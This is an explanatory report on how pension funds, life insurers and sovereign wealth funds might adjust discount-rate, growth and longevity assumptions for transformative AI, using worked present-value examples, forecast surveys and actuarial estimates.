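# How pension funds, life insurers and sovereign funds should treat transformative AI in their long-term assumptions

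## What do these institutions assume, and where would AI enter?

Pension funds, life insurers and sovereign wealth funds invest money now to pay for things decades away. A pension fund that admits a 25-year-old member this year may still be paying that person's pension in the 2080s. To judge whether they hold enough, these institutions have to assume how long people will live, how fast economies and wages will grow, and what their investments will earn. Actuaries, who value pension and insurance promises, call their central assumption a best estimate, meaning that it should be neither cautious nor optimistic. They base it mostly on long records of deaths, pay and investment returns, and revise it gradually. Rapid progress in artificial intelligence could make those records a poor guide to lifespans, growth, wages and returns, all in the same decade.

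### What each institution owes

A defined-benefit pension fund promises its members an income for life, usually set by a formula based on salary and years of service. *Old-Age Provision*, Albrecher, Embrechts and colleagues' summary of a 2015 forum of academics, insurers and regulators, contrasts this with defined-contribution plans, which pay out whatever the member's own account has built up. The individual bears the risk in a pure defined-contribution plan, while in a defined-benefit plan the employer bears it, backed by taxpayers if the employer is public.

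Wrong assumptions can be expensive. Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026), an annual survey of 253 US state and local plans, puts employers' contributions at 31.83 cents per dollar of payroll, more than three times the rate in 2001. Of that, 9.42 cents pays for new benefits, and the rest pays down the shortfall on benefits that workers have already earned.

Life insurers are in the same business through annuities, in which a customer pays a lump sum and the insurer pays an income until the customer dies. If customers live longer than the insurer assumed, it has no employer or taxpayer to turn to. Its shareholders' capital has to absorb the loss, so regulators prescribe in detail how insurers value the payments they have promised.

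Most sovereign wealth funds owe nobody a fixed payment. Their governments instead set an expected return and a spending rule. Norway's rule, for example, ties withdrawals from its oil fund over time to the fund's expected real return (after inflation), which the government put at 4% in 2001 and cut to 3% in 2017. If the expected return is too high, the present generation spends money meant for later ones.

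### What a promise is worth today

An institution's liability is the value today of the payments it has promised. A payment due in the future counts for less than one due now, because money set aside today earns a return in the meantime. The discount rate is the annual rate that turns the future payment into a value today. For a pension of 1 a year, paid at the end of each year for T years and discounted at a rate r, the present value is:

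PV = 1/(1+r) + 1/(1+r)² + … + 1/(1+r)^T = [1 − (1+r)^(−T)] / r

A pension of 1 a year after inflation, paid for 22 years (roughly from age 65 to 87), is worth 17.66 today at a real discount rate of 2%. With that sum, the fund can make payments totalling 22 if its investments earn 2% above inflation. The last payment accounts for 0.65 of the 17.66.

Small changes in either input change the pension's value considerably. The same pension is worth 19.66 at a real rate of 1% and 15.94 at 3%. If the rate stays at 2% but the pensioner lives five years longer, the value rises 17% to 20.71.

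The example assumes that the length of life is certain. In practice, an actuary multiplies each payment by the probability that the pensioner will be alive to collect it. Uncertainty lowers the pension's value slightly, because the extra payments to people who live long come late and are discounted more. If half of a group drew the pension for 12 years and half for 32, the average would still be 22 years, but the average value would fall to 17.02.

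A sovereign fund can use the same formula with no end date. If the expected real return is r, an income of 1 a year forever is worth 1/r, so at 3% a fund of 100 supports spending of 3 a year. Raising the assumption to 4% increases permitted spending by a third, before the fund has earned anything extra.

### Where the discount rate comes from

Institutions that owe nearly identical pensions discount them at very different rates, and news about AI would change some of those rates much faster than others.

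The most direct method takes the rate from the bond market on the day of the valuation. US companies value their pension promises with the yields of high-grade corporate bonds, so the rate combines a government bond yield with a premium for credit risk. *Pension Funding Index August 2026* (2026), by the actuarial firm Milliman, covers the 100 largest company plans and records a rise in their discount rate from 5.61% in June to 6.02% in July, or 41 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The plans' investments lost 1.55% in July, but their funded ratio, which is assets divided by liabilities, rose to 112.1% because the higher rate shrank the liabilities to $1.156 trillion. In the example, a rise of the same size in the real rate would reduce the pension's value from 17.66 to 16.92.

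Discount rates move in both directions, and a fall can lower a pension plan's funded ratio even when its investments do well. Milliman's *Pension Funding Index September 2026* (2026) puts the rate at 6.00% for August. It rose to 6.47% in September and fell to 6.20% in October, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Falling Discount Rates Drive Milliman 100's Largest Funding Decline This Year*. The funded ratio fell by about two percentage points in October, even though the plans' investments earned 1.43%, well over twice the expected monthly return. British schemes had a similar month. In Actuarial Post's *October gilt yield fall brings funding deterioration*, a model scheme invested for growth drops from 94.0% funded to 92.5% as UK government bond yields fall, while one holding assets chosen to match its promises loses only half a percentage point.

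None of these movements required a committee decision. If bond investors came to expect transformative AI and yields moved, the change would appear in company accounts at the next valuation. But a market-based rate reflects only the expectations that bond buyers trade on.

European insurers also start from market prices, but only up to a certain maturity. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU supervisor, publishes a common risk-free curve each month on its page *Risk-free interest rate term structures*, with one rate for every maturity. Addactis' *Risk-free rate curves and EIOPA data* (2026), a software vendor's guide, explains that the euro curve is based on swap rates (the fixed rates that traders accept in exchange for floating ones) for maturities up to 20 years. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/349* (2026) sets the rates for reporting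 dates from the end of December 2025 to 30 March 2026, including 2.863% for a euro payment due in 10 years and 3.209% for one due in 20.

Twenty years is the "last liquid point" for the euro, the longest maturity at which trading counts as deep enough to rely on under the rules. Beyond 20 years, the curve moves towards a long-run anchor called the ultimate forward rate. A forward rate is the interest rate for a period that starts in the future, such as the single year that begins 60 years from now. The official curve therefore flattens out, with rates of 3.285% for 30 years and 3.311% for 60. EIOPA (2026) has kept the euro anchor at 3.30% for 2027.

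The anchor hardly moves because of how EIOPA calculates it. EIOPA takes a simple average of short-term real interest rates in a group of large economies for every year since 1961 and adds the central bank's inflation target. If the sum differs from the current anchor by at least 15 basis points, it moves the anchor by 15 basis points. EIOPA's *Report on the calculation of the UFR for 2025* (2024) shows a typical year, in which an average real rate of 1.20% plus a target of 2% gave 3.20%, too close to the existing 3.30% to trigger a change. In the same report, the real rate for 2022 is −6.55%, by far the lowest in the series, yet it lowered the average by only about 0.13 percentage points. If AI pushed real short-term rates to 5%, about their level in the late 1980s, and held them there for ten years, the average would rise by roughly half a percentage point on EIOPA's figures.

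Expectations, unlike past rates, play no part in this calculation. This fits awkwardly with the EU's insurance rules, which, according to Actuarial Post's *EIOPA consults on methodology to derive UFR under SolvencyII*, require the anchor to be stable and to change only when long-term expectations change. EIOPA's method keeps the anchor stable by using six decades of history in place of expectations. This is reasonable if the future resembles the period since 1961, but transformative AI would, almost by definition, make it different.

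How much this matters depends on the customers' ages. EIOPA says the anchor affects only payments due after the last liquid point, and judges that small changes to it have a limited effect on solvency. Only two of the 22 payments in the example pension fall that late, but every payment does for a 35-year-old whose annuity starts at 65. AI also has the most time to change the outcome of these later payments. EIOPA (2026) will apply a revised method from 30 January 2027 that loosens the arrangement somewhat. According to an EIOPA question-and-answer page, the extrapolation will use forward rates from both sides of the point where it begins.

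Most US state and local plans instead discount their liabilities at the return they expect on their own investments. The Texas Municipal Retirement System's *Investment Allocation and Rates of Return for Fiscal Year 2026* describes the usual method, which is to weight the expected return on each asset class by its target share of the portfolio and add up the results. The Texas system has assumed 6.75% since the end of 2015, through a pandemic, a period of near-zero interest rates and the steepest rise in rates for forty years. Alaska's board reviewed its assumption in June 2026 and kept it at 7.25%, according to the Alaska Division of Retirement and Benefits' *Actuarial Experience Study*. The national average that month was 6.88% and the median was 7.0%, according to Equable Institute's *Current Assumed Rate of Return for State Pensions*.

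These rates change slowly. The average was 8.1% when the 2008 recession hit, and boards have taken most of two decades to lower it by 1.2 points. Equable Institute still considers the present level too optimistic. Boards move slowly partly because a cut makes a plan look worse funded as soon as they approve it. Of the $1.33 trillion in unfunded liabilities whose causes Equable Institute could trace, $478 billion came from changes to actuarial assumptions, more than from poor investment returns.

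The method's deeper weakness is that it ties the recorded value of a promise to the riskiness of the assets behind it. If a board came to expect an AI boom in share prices, it could raise its assumed return and shrink the plan's liability on paper, even though the plan would owe each pensioner the same amount. Albrecher and colleagues define a market-consistent value as a realistic assessment of what it costs to produce the promised payments, so such a value would exclude a hoped-for return on shares. If that return falls short, higher contributions or lower benefits have to make up the difference, as NASRA, the state retirement administrators' association, notes in *Public Pension Plan Investment Return Assumptions* (2024).

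| Source of the discount rate | Who uses it | Recent figure | Response to a change in AI expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields on high-grade corporate bonds | US company plans | 6.20%, October 2026 | At once, if bond investors share the change |
| Euro swap rates, up to 20 years | EU insurers | 3.209% at 20 years, end of 2025 | At once in the market, then in the next official curve |
| Expected return on the plan's assets | Many US public plans | 6.88% on average, June 2026 | Slowly, when a board votes |
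| Ultimate forward rate, beyond 20 years | EU insurers | 3.30% for 2027 | Never directly; past rates move it by at most 0.15 points a year |

The choice of method also changes the measured value of the pension promise. With inflation at 2%, the example pension is worth about 13.4 at the average discount rate of US public plans and about 19.3 at the European 20-year rate. Some of that gap reflects the difference between dollar and euro interest rates, but much of it arises because the US plans count the expected reward for investment risk in advance.

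### Three routes into the accounts

Transformative AI means AI that changes growth, work or survival as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some papers set a numerical threshold of about 30% economic growth a year. By December 2026, AI had advanced a lot but met neither standard. The leading systems could often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had settled several famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people were using AI in some form. But growth and death rates in the large economies, the figures an actuary would look at, were still within their usual ranges.

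The simplest way AI could affect these institutions is by changing how long people live. If AI speeds up medical research and people live longer, pension funds and annuity insurers make more payments. In the example, each further year of life adds about 0.63, or 3.6%, to the cost. Equable Institute expects that even a few added years of life could require hundreds of millions of dollars in extra contributions. The extra payments are spread over decades, but the increase in liabilities can appear in the accounts all at once, when the actuary adopts a new table of death rates. Misused or uncontrolled AI could also shorten lives, which would reduce pension liabilities. A sovereign fund with no pensioners has no direct exposure to changes in lifespan.

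AI could affect these institutions more broadly through growth and asset returns, because these influence the value of what the institutions own as well as how much they collect. Equable Institute estimates that US public plans hold 8% to 10% of their assets in AI-related companies, or $513 billion to $642 billion, and considers this a likely undercount because private funds and outside managers disclose little. Those holdings pay off if AI delivers the profits that investors expect, but if it doesn't, nearly every plan loses money on the same shares at once.

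Growth also affects public plans through payroll. Governments usually contribute a percentage of pay, so if AI lets them employ fewer people, the same percentage brings in fewer dollars while the existing shortfall remains. A mild version of this happened in 2025 without AI. States on average paid more than the full required percentage, but payrolls grew more slowly than planners had projected, and contributions fell short of the Equable Institute's forecast. Tax revenue, which backs every public pension, would rise if AI enlarged the economy and could fall if AI destroyed more jobs than it created.

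The remaining route is interest rates. They determine the value of promised payments wherever accounts use market yields, and the price of the bonds that institutions hold against those promises. On standard economic reasoning, faster expected growth would push real rates up. Equable Institute's list of channels covers investments, the value of benefits, government finances and the running of the plans, but has no separate heading for interest rates. That is understandable for plans that discount at an expected return, but an insurer would have to include them.

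### Why the routes have to be considered together

AI could raise or lower the value of a pension, depending on how it changes both lifespans and the discount rate. If AI adds five years to the example pension and the real discount rate stays at 2%, the value rises from 17.66 to 20.71. If AI also lifts the real rate to 3%, the value is 18.33, and a rate of about 3.3% would cancel the increase from longer life. If the rate instead falls to 1%, perhaps because people save more for a longer old age, the value rises by 33% to 23.56. This is more than the sum of the two separate effects, because the added payments come last and late payments are the most sensitive to the rate.

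Nobody knows which combination of longevity and economic change to expect. Albrecher and colleagues found it hard to determine how accelerating longevity would affect the economy, even without considering a technology that might affect both. Equable Institute considers it plausible, though not the likely outcome, that AI will disappoint investors and weaken the tax base but still lengthen lives through better medicine.

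Accounting rules can hide the interaction. A public plan whose board did not change its assumed return would record the five extra years as a rise of about 12% in the cost of the pension, whatever had happened to interest rates. A company plan that discounts at market yields might record no change in the same circumstances.

A fund can fall short even if the value of its liability hasn't changed. A fund might have bought inflation-linked bonds to match the original 22 payments exactly. When the real rate rises from 2% to 3.3%, those bonds fall in value from 17.66 to 15.47 times the annual pension. The promise now runs for 27 years and is still worth about 17.7 times the annual pension. The fund is therefore short by more than two years' pension, even though it had hedged the original payments correctly against interest rates.

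## How fast might AI make economies grow?

Published estimates of AI's effect vary between adding a few hundredths of a percentage point to annual growth and doubling the economy every two or three years. Faster growth would normally push interest rates up, but Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* describes two models by Caleb Maresca, and in one of them the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

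### What official forecasters assume

An institution without its own growth model can start from an official projection, such as the one the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) produces for the US Congress. In CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), real GDP (the economy's output after inflation) grows by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. This already includes some benefit from AI, because CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more people use generative AI (which produces text, images and code). But CBO also expects an ageing population to hold back the labour supply. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts the AI boost at only 0.1 percentage points a year. The Trump administration expected total growth of 3.0%.

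Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is more pessimistic about productivity. In November 2025 it forecast that trend productivity growth would rise from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*). The OBR had not changed this judgement significantly for eight years, according to Thwaites and Christensen's *Trend setters* (2025). Economists at Pantheon Macroeconomics cite AI as one reason not to assume that productivity will stay almost stagnant (City AM, *OBR risks being 'unreasonably pessimistic' as Reeves set to be given leeway*).

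The OBR estimates that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth over the next decade, according to AllMind AI's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour*, an automated summary of a news report. Most of that would come after the OBR's five-year forecast ends. A pension scheme that extended the official 2030 figures into the 2050s would therefore omit most of the OBR's estimated gain from AI.

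### Why some estimates are so small

The low estimates rest on a multiplication:

gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy's costs in tasks that AI takes on × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI takes on tasks that make up 5% of costs and does them 14% more cheaply, the economy can produce the same output with 0.7% fewer resources. Spread over ten years, that is a gain of 0.07 percentage points a year. The two inputs are illustrative, but the result equals Daron Acemoglu's (2024) estimate, the most sceptical of those reviewed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Acemoglu judged that most tasks exposed to AI were worth little, could not yet be automated reliably, or both.

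More optimistic assumptions give much larger estimates. If AI took on tasks making up half of all costs and saved 30% on them, productivity would rise 15%, or about 1.4 points a year for a decade. Most of the estimates that Karger and colleagues collect lie between that figure and Acemoglu's 0.07 points. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) expect 0.25 to 0.6 points a year, and Aghion and Bunel (2024) expect 0.5 to 1.3, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. Acemoglu's assumptions describe the AI of 2024. Systems that can finish a day's skilled work affect more tasks and save more on each, so 0.07 points now looks low as a central estimate for the coming decades.

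For a fund that plans over fifty years, it matters a great deal whether AI raises output once or raises its growth rate permanently. In task-based estimates, growth returns to its old rate once AI has taken over the tasks it can do. Arnon (2025), using a University of Pennsylvania budget model, estimates that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and by only 3.7% by 2075, and will add less than 0.04 percentage points to annual growth in the long run. Aghion and Bunel also think the boost to growth will probably fade, unless AI automates the production of new ideas.

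### How growth could become explosive

Predictions of explosive growth start from AI that can replace nearly all human labour, including research. Today an economy can build more machines, but its workforce grows slowly, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If AI and robots could do people's jobs, the economy could build its workforce as well. In the simplest model of this, output is proportional to capital and the growth rate is:

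g = sA − δ

Here s is the share of output that people invest, A is the yearly output from one unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With s at 25%, A at 0.3 and δ at 5%, the economy grows 2.5% a year. If machines that needed no workers could produce output worth their own cost every year, A would be 1 and the economy would grow 20% a year.

That growth is fast but steady. It speeds up if AI also does the research, because more output funds more AI researchers, whose discoveries raise A, which raises output again. Trammell and Korinek (2023), a survey of such models summarised by Karger and colleagues, finds that this feedback can produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. For example, if each doubling of output takes half as long as the previous one and the first takes 20 years, at 3.5% a year, the next three take 10, 5 and 2.5 years.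 Growth during the fourth doubling averages 32% a year, above the 30% threshold that some papers set for transformative AI. Output would become infinite after 40 years if this pattern continued, so energy, materials or something else would have to stop it before then.

The research loop would also require AI to add research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, cite 2020 work by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who found that researchers in many fields had become less productive as new ideas became harder to find.

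Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) give explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if someone develops AI that can substitute broadly for human labour. They acknowledge that regulation, physical limits or failures to make AI do what people intend could prevent it. Korinek (2024) models an economy in which productivity grows more than 18% a year but wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

### What slow tasks do to the total

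The main economic objection to explosive growth is that output depends on many kinds of work at once, and the kinds that stay slow limit the total. Economists associate this argument with William Baumol.

Suppose a unit of output takes 100 hours of work: 30 on tasks that AI can speed up and 70 on tasks that it can't, such as bedside care. If AI makes the first group ten times as fast, those 30 hours shrink to 3 and the total falls to 73, so output per hour rises 37%. If AI does the same tasks instantly, the total falls to 70 hours and output per hour rises 43%. Over 20 years, output per hour grows 1.6% a year in the first case and 1.8% in the second, so making AI infinitely fast instead of ten times as fast adds only about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

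Widening the range of tasks AI can speed up helps far more. If AI could speed up 90 of the 100 hours tenfold, the total would fall to 19 hours. Output per hour would be 5.3 times as high, equivalent to growth of 8.7% a year for 20 years. The remaining 10 hours would still cap the gain at tenfold, however good AI became at everything else.

The example assumes that every unit of output needs the tasks in fixed proportions. If customers buy more of what has become cheap and less of what has stayed expensive, slow tasks hold growth back less. People who expect explosive growth could also reply that capable robots would take over the 70 hours. The dispute is therefore largely about whether any essential work will stay slow, either because machines can't do it or because laws and preferences reserve it for people.

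### What economists and forecasters expect

The most detailed survey so far is by Karger and colleagues, many of them at the Forecasting Research Institute. From October 2025 to February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or in AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

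Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030 and estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best overall match to reality. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a human, and the researchers reminded respondents that adoption might lag behind ability.

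Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. Respondents then forecast average annual US GDP growth over two five-year periods, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one in turn.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI (10th to 90th percentile) |
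|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

Even if AI outperforms people at most tasks, the median economist expects growth to be slower than the 4.06% a year the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. Economists most often attributed this to slow adoption, noting that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

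The economists' overall growth forecast for 2025–29 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compare it with. The exception is the White House budget office's forecast of 2.8%. The gap is wider for 2045–49, when the two available long-run projections put growth at 1.3% and 1.6%. An extra percentage point of growth a year for 25 years makes an economy about 28% larger. A fund could therefore raise its long-term growth assumption noticeably without expecting explosive growth.

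The survey's sample limits how far an institution can trust these numbers. Only 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper, describes the economists as "leading", but only two came from the sampling group of Nobel laureates and other prominent names. The researchers reweighted the economists by experience and region, which changed the results little, but this can't correct for a special interest in AI among people willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

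The survey is also a poor guide to the extremes. The researchers capped growth at 10% a year when they combined individual answers into one distribution for each group, to keep outliers from dominating. The AI experts' 90th percentile reached the cap, and some experts had forecast growth well above it.

AI has also improved since the survey closed, and the leading systems' record on day-long software jobs is already close to the software part of the slow scenario for 2030. Respondents might now give that scenario less weight, but this alone would not change their growth forecasts much, because they disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* notes that differing views about AI's capabilities account for only a tiny fraction of the variation in growth forecasts for 2030. It also describes the institute's monthly panel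 of several hundred experts, who most often rank AI's eventual importance with that of electricity and the car, and give AI roughly a one-in-three chance of matching the printing press.

For public pension plans, the survey's employment forecasts may matter as much as its growth forecasts. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the share of adults in or seeking work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% by 2050. AI would cause roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million lost jobs. Care and service work would rise to 57% of the labour force, which fits the argument that people move to bottleneck tasks that machines have not sped up. GDP would be 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast, but pension contributions based on pay might not rise with it.

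### The Dallas Fed's four futures

Wynne and Derr, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, chart the whole range in four scenarios for US output per person. In the first, it keeps growing at about 1.9% a year, a trend that has held since 1870 through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of computers. In the second, AI raises annual growth by 0.3 percentage points for a decade.

The remaining two follow from a technological singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes rapid and unpredictable. In the benign version, machines eventually learn to produce everything and scarcity ends, so output per person shoots upwards. In the other, machines turn hostile, humanity dies out and output falls to zero.

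Wynne and Derr see little empirical evidence for giving much weight to either extreme and call the 0.3-point boost more reasonable. Moneywise estimates that boost would be worth roughly $2,900 per person a year by 2050. But Goldman Sachs economists estimate a boost of 0.3 to 3.0 points a year for a decade, with a median of 1.5, so 0.3 is the bottom of their range. Over a decade, a 0.3-point boost raises output per person by about 3%, a 1.5-point boost by about 16%, and a 3.0-point boost by about a third. An institution that copied the four scenarios would have none between a 3% gain and the end of scarcity, where many of the published estimates fall.

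The two singularity lines are hypothetical and have no probabilities attached. A fund can't prepare for extinction through its assumptions, because nobody would be left to pay or collect a pension. The benign singularity is harder to dismiss, because a fund would still have to meet its obligations while prices, wages and returns changed rapidly during the transition.

### Has productivity started to accelerate?

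The US economy and its productivity have recently grown at ordinary rates. The economy grew by an average of 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew about 1% a year over the same period, according to the data that Karger and colleagues gave their respondents.

The signs are clearer within industries. The Dallas Fed's *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity* (2026) reports that US sectors more exposed to AI have had faster productivity growth, and that other countries show a similar pattern. Those sectors might have been improving faster anyway, but coincidence is less likely when the pattern recurs across countries.

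Federal Reserve officials see AI's effect on spending more clearly than its effect on productivity. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson discussed this on 13 November 2026 in the speech *New technology, old questions*. According to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026), he said that AI could increase productive capacity "substantially but gradually", and that the size and timing of the gains were uncertain. *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (Schneider, 2026) reports that six days after the speech, he told a conference that spending on data centres and computing equipment was already pushing up demand and inflation. Strong GDP growth during a building boom is therefore weak evidence that AI has made the economy more productive.

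Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh is more hopeful than Jefferson. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Warsh argued growth could stay "substantially higher than the long-run average" if AI broadens the generation of ideas. He also warned that disappointing returns on AI investment could bring down share prices and slow the economy, and said the Fed's staff had begun to evaluate different scenarios.

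Nobody will be able to settle this quickly from the statistics. Williams (2026), in *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking*, calls understanding structural change as it happens one of the most fundamental challenges for economic policymakers. As a rough illustration, suppose that productivity growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. An average over n years then has a standard error of 1.5/√n. If a rise in the trend must be two standard errors to stand out, a forecaster would need 4 years of data to detect a 1.5-point rise and 36 years to detect a 0.5-point rise.

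## How much longer could AI let people live?

Estimates of how far AI could lengthen life differ even more than estimates of growth. Actuaries and consultants who have estimated it mostly arrive at two to seven extra years, while the head of one leading AI company has suggested that average lifespans could double to 150. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about science. The rest comes from how death rates translate into life expectancy, which makes large gains very hard to achieve by tackling one disease at a time.

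### From death rates to years of life

An adult's chance of dying within a year rises by roughly 10% with each birthday, so it doubles about every seven years. Benjamin Gompertz, a London actuary, noticed the pattern in 1825. In symbols, the death rate at age x is:

m(x) = A × e^(bx), with b ≈ 0.1

If AI reduced every death rate by a share c, everyone would face the death rates of a younger person. The difference in age would be:

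years younger = ln(1/(1 − c)) / b

Cutting death rates by 20% gives a 65-year-old the death rates of someone 2.2 years younger, and halving them gives the rates of someone 6.9 years younger. The gain in life expectancy is smaller. The average man of 62.8 has only about 1.6 more years left than the average man of 65, because some men die between those ages.

Real death rates follow the pattern closely enough for the formula to be useful. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which describes the United States in 2023, a man's yearly chance of dying climbs from 1.6% at 65 to 26% at 95. That is an average rise of 9.7% for each year of age, and the figure for women is 10.7%. Cutting every later death rate in the table by the same proportion gives these results:

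| Cut in every death rate | Equivalent to being younger by | Extra years for a man of 65 | Extra years for a woman of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 years | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 years | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Two thirds | 11.0 years | 9.1 | 8.8 |

A man of 65 has 18.1 years left at the 2023 rates. To gain ten more, he would need death rates about 70% lower.

The table assumes that the whole cut arrives at once. If death rates instead fell by an extra 1% a year, they would be 18% lower after 20 years. Someone aged 65 today would not get the full reduction until 85, but someone aged 45 would have it from the start of retirement. A pension fund is therefore more exposed to AI-driven longevity through its working members than through its pensioners.

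### Why curing one disease adds so little

Suppose one disease causes a quarter of deaths at every age, and AI cures it immediately. The life expectancy of a 65-year-old man would rise by only 2.2 years, because the people the disease would have killed can still die of other causes, and that risk doubles every seven years.

Cures add more years of life in combination than they would separately. If AI also cured a disease behind another quarter of deaths, the second cure would add 3.4 years to the first cure's 2.2, for a total gain of 5.6 years. Similarly, speeding up the slow tasks that limit economic growth has a larger effect when several are sped up together.

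WTW, a consultancy that advises pension schemes, published rough illustrations in March 2025 of how AI might affect British life expectancy within a decade. It did not assign them probabilities.

| Development | Possible gain in life expectancy |
|---|---|
| Widespread screening for many cancers | 2 months |
| A drug that slows or cures Alzheimer's disease | Under 1 month if it slows onset, 3 months if it cures |
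| Cancer treatment twice as effective, through targeted vaccines | 6 months |
| Half as many deaths from surgery | Under 1 month |
| Slower progression of diabetes and fewer deaths from it | 6 months |
| Better diet and exercise across the population | 1 year |
| Far fewer deaths among people waiting for treatment | 4 months |

The gains add up to a little under three years. WTW warns that they might overlap or offset one another, and considers a total gain of a couple of years feasible. It estimates that this would raise the liabilities of a typical defined-benefit scheme by about 10%.

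The largest gain would come from better diet and exercise, which depends less on scientific discovery than on people changing their habits. AI coaching on phones and watches might help, but people who buy health trackers may already look after themselves.

WTW also worked out a much more extreme case, in which medicine makes a century's progress in ten years. The projection model WTW used projects that a 65-year-old's remaining life expectancy will rise from about 23 years to about 30 over the next hundred years. If that whole increase came within a decade, liabilities would rise by about 25%. Similarly, adding seven years of payments to the 22-year example pension raises its value by 24%.

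### What actuaries have estimated

The Society of Actuaries' *The Potential Impact of AI on Human Longevity* (2025) collects nine essays, which give their writers' own views. Several list medical uses of AI without estimating their effect on death rates, while three go further.

Gordon Woo, who works on risk models at the analytics firm Moody's, suggests that US life expectancy might rise by five years between 2030 and 2055. It rose by 3.3 years between 1990 and 2015, and health economists whom Woo cites attribute 44% of that gain to public health and 35% to drugs. Woo expects AI to halve drug development time and to improve diagnosis and public health.

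Faster drug development alone would not add five years of life. If a drug takes 12 years to develop and AI cuts that to six, each drug arrives six years sooner, so about 31 years' worth of new drugs would arrive in the 25 years from 2030. At the rate new drugs lengthened lives in 1990–2015, that extra quarter would add roughly 0.3 years. The rest of Woo's gain would have to come from AI finding more or better drugs, and from improvements outside the drug industry.

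Nate Worrell and Lisanne Horvat-Gitsels, also of Moody's, ran 100,000 simulations of a model with five drivers of longevity: lifestyle, the health environment, medical treatment, regenerative medicine and anti-ageing therapies. When they combined a favourable AI scenario for each driver, the median life expectancy of a 50-year-old rose by 2.2 years, to 35.9 more years for men and 37.4 for women. In the original model, an outcome that good had only about a 3% chance.

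Treatment breakthroughs had by far the largest effect. In a single fixed scenario, they alone added 2.5 years to men's lives, while no other driver added more than 0.7. Worrell and Horvat-Gitsels call gains from regenerative medicine and anti-ageing therapies quite speculative. They estimated how many years the chosen scenarios would add, but didn't test whether AI will bring those scenarios about.

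Kailan Shang, of the consultancy Aon, describes gains in life expectancy of 5, 10 and 20 years without saying how likely each one is. For a man of 65, a 10-year gain would require death rates about 70% lower, and a 20-year gain about 90% lower. Shang says a 5-year gain spread over 20 to 30 years can be managed by regularly updating mortality tables, but thinks a 20-year gain would leave many pension plans unsustainable without drastic reform.

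All of these writers had to rely on judgement, because death records can't show the effect of something that has not happened yet. In *How Might the Use of AI to Improve Life Expectancy*, Dave (2025), a longevity actuary, calls this the "precedent problem": a forecast that extends past trends assumes that their causes will continue. Dave would model AI as a separate cause, as actuaries already do with smoking and obesity.

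### The case for much longer lives

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the best-known argument for a far larger change. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and trained as a biologist. He predicts that once AI can do nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing laboratory work, it will compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

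Amodei argues that a few discoveries drive most of the progress in biology. He counts roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, for about 25 years before anyone made it into a gene-editing tool. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many very capable AI systems could pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes that AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as often. He doubts that the rate could rise a hundredfold, because cells and animals take time to grow and experiments need repeating.

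Amodei says life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75, so a 21st century compressed by this faster progress would be "on trend" if it doubled life expectancy again to 150, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*. He told a panel at Davos that this might take five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

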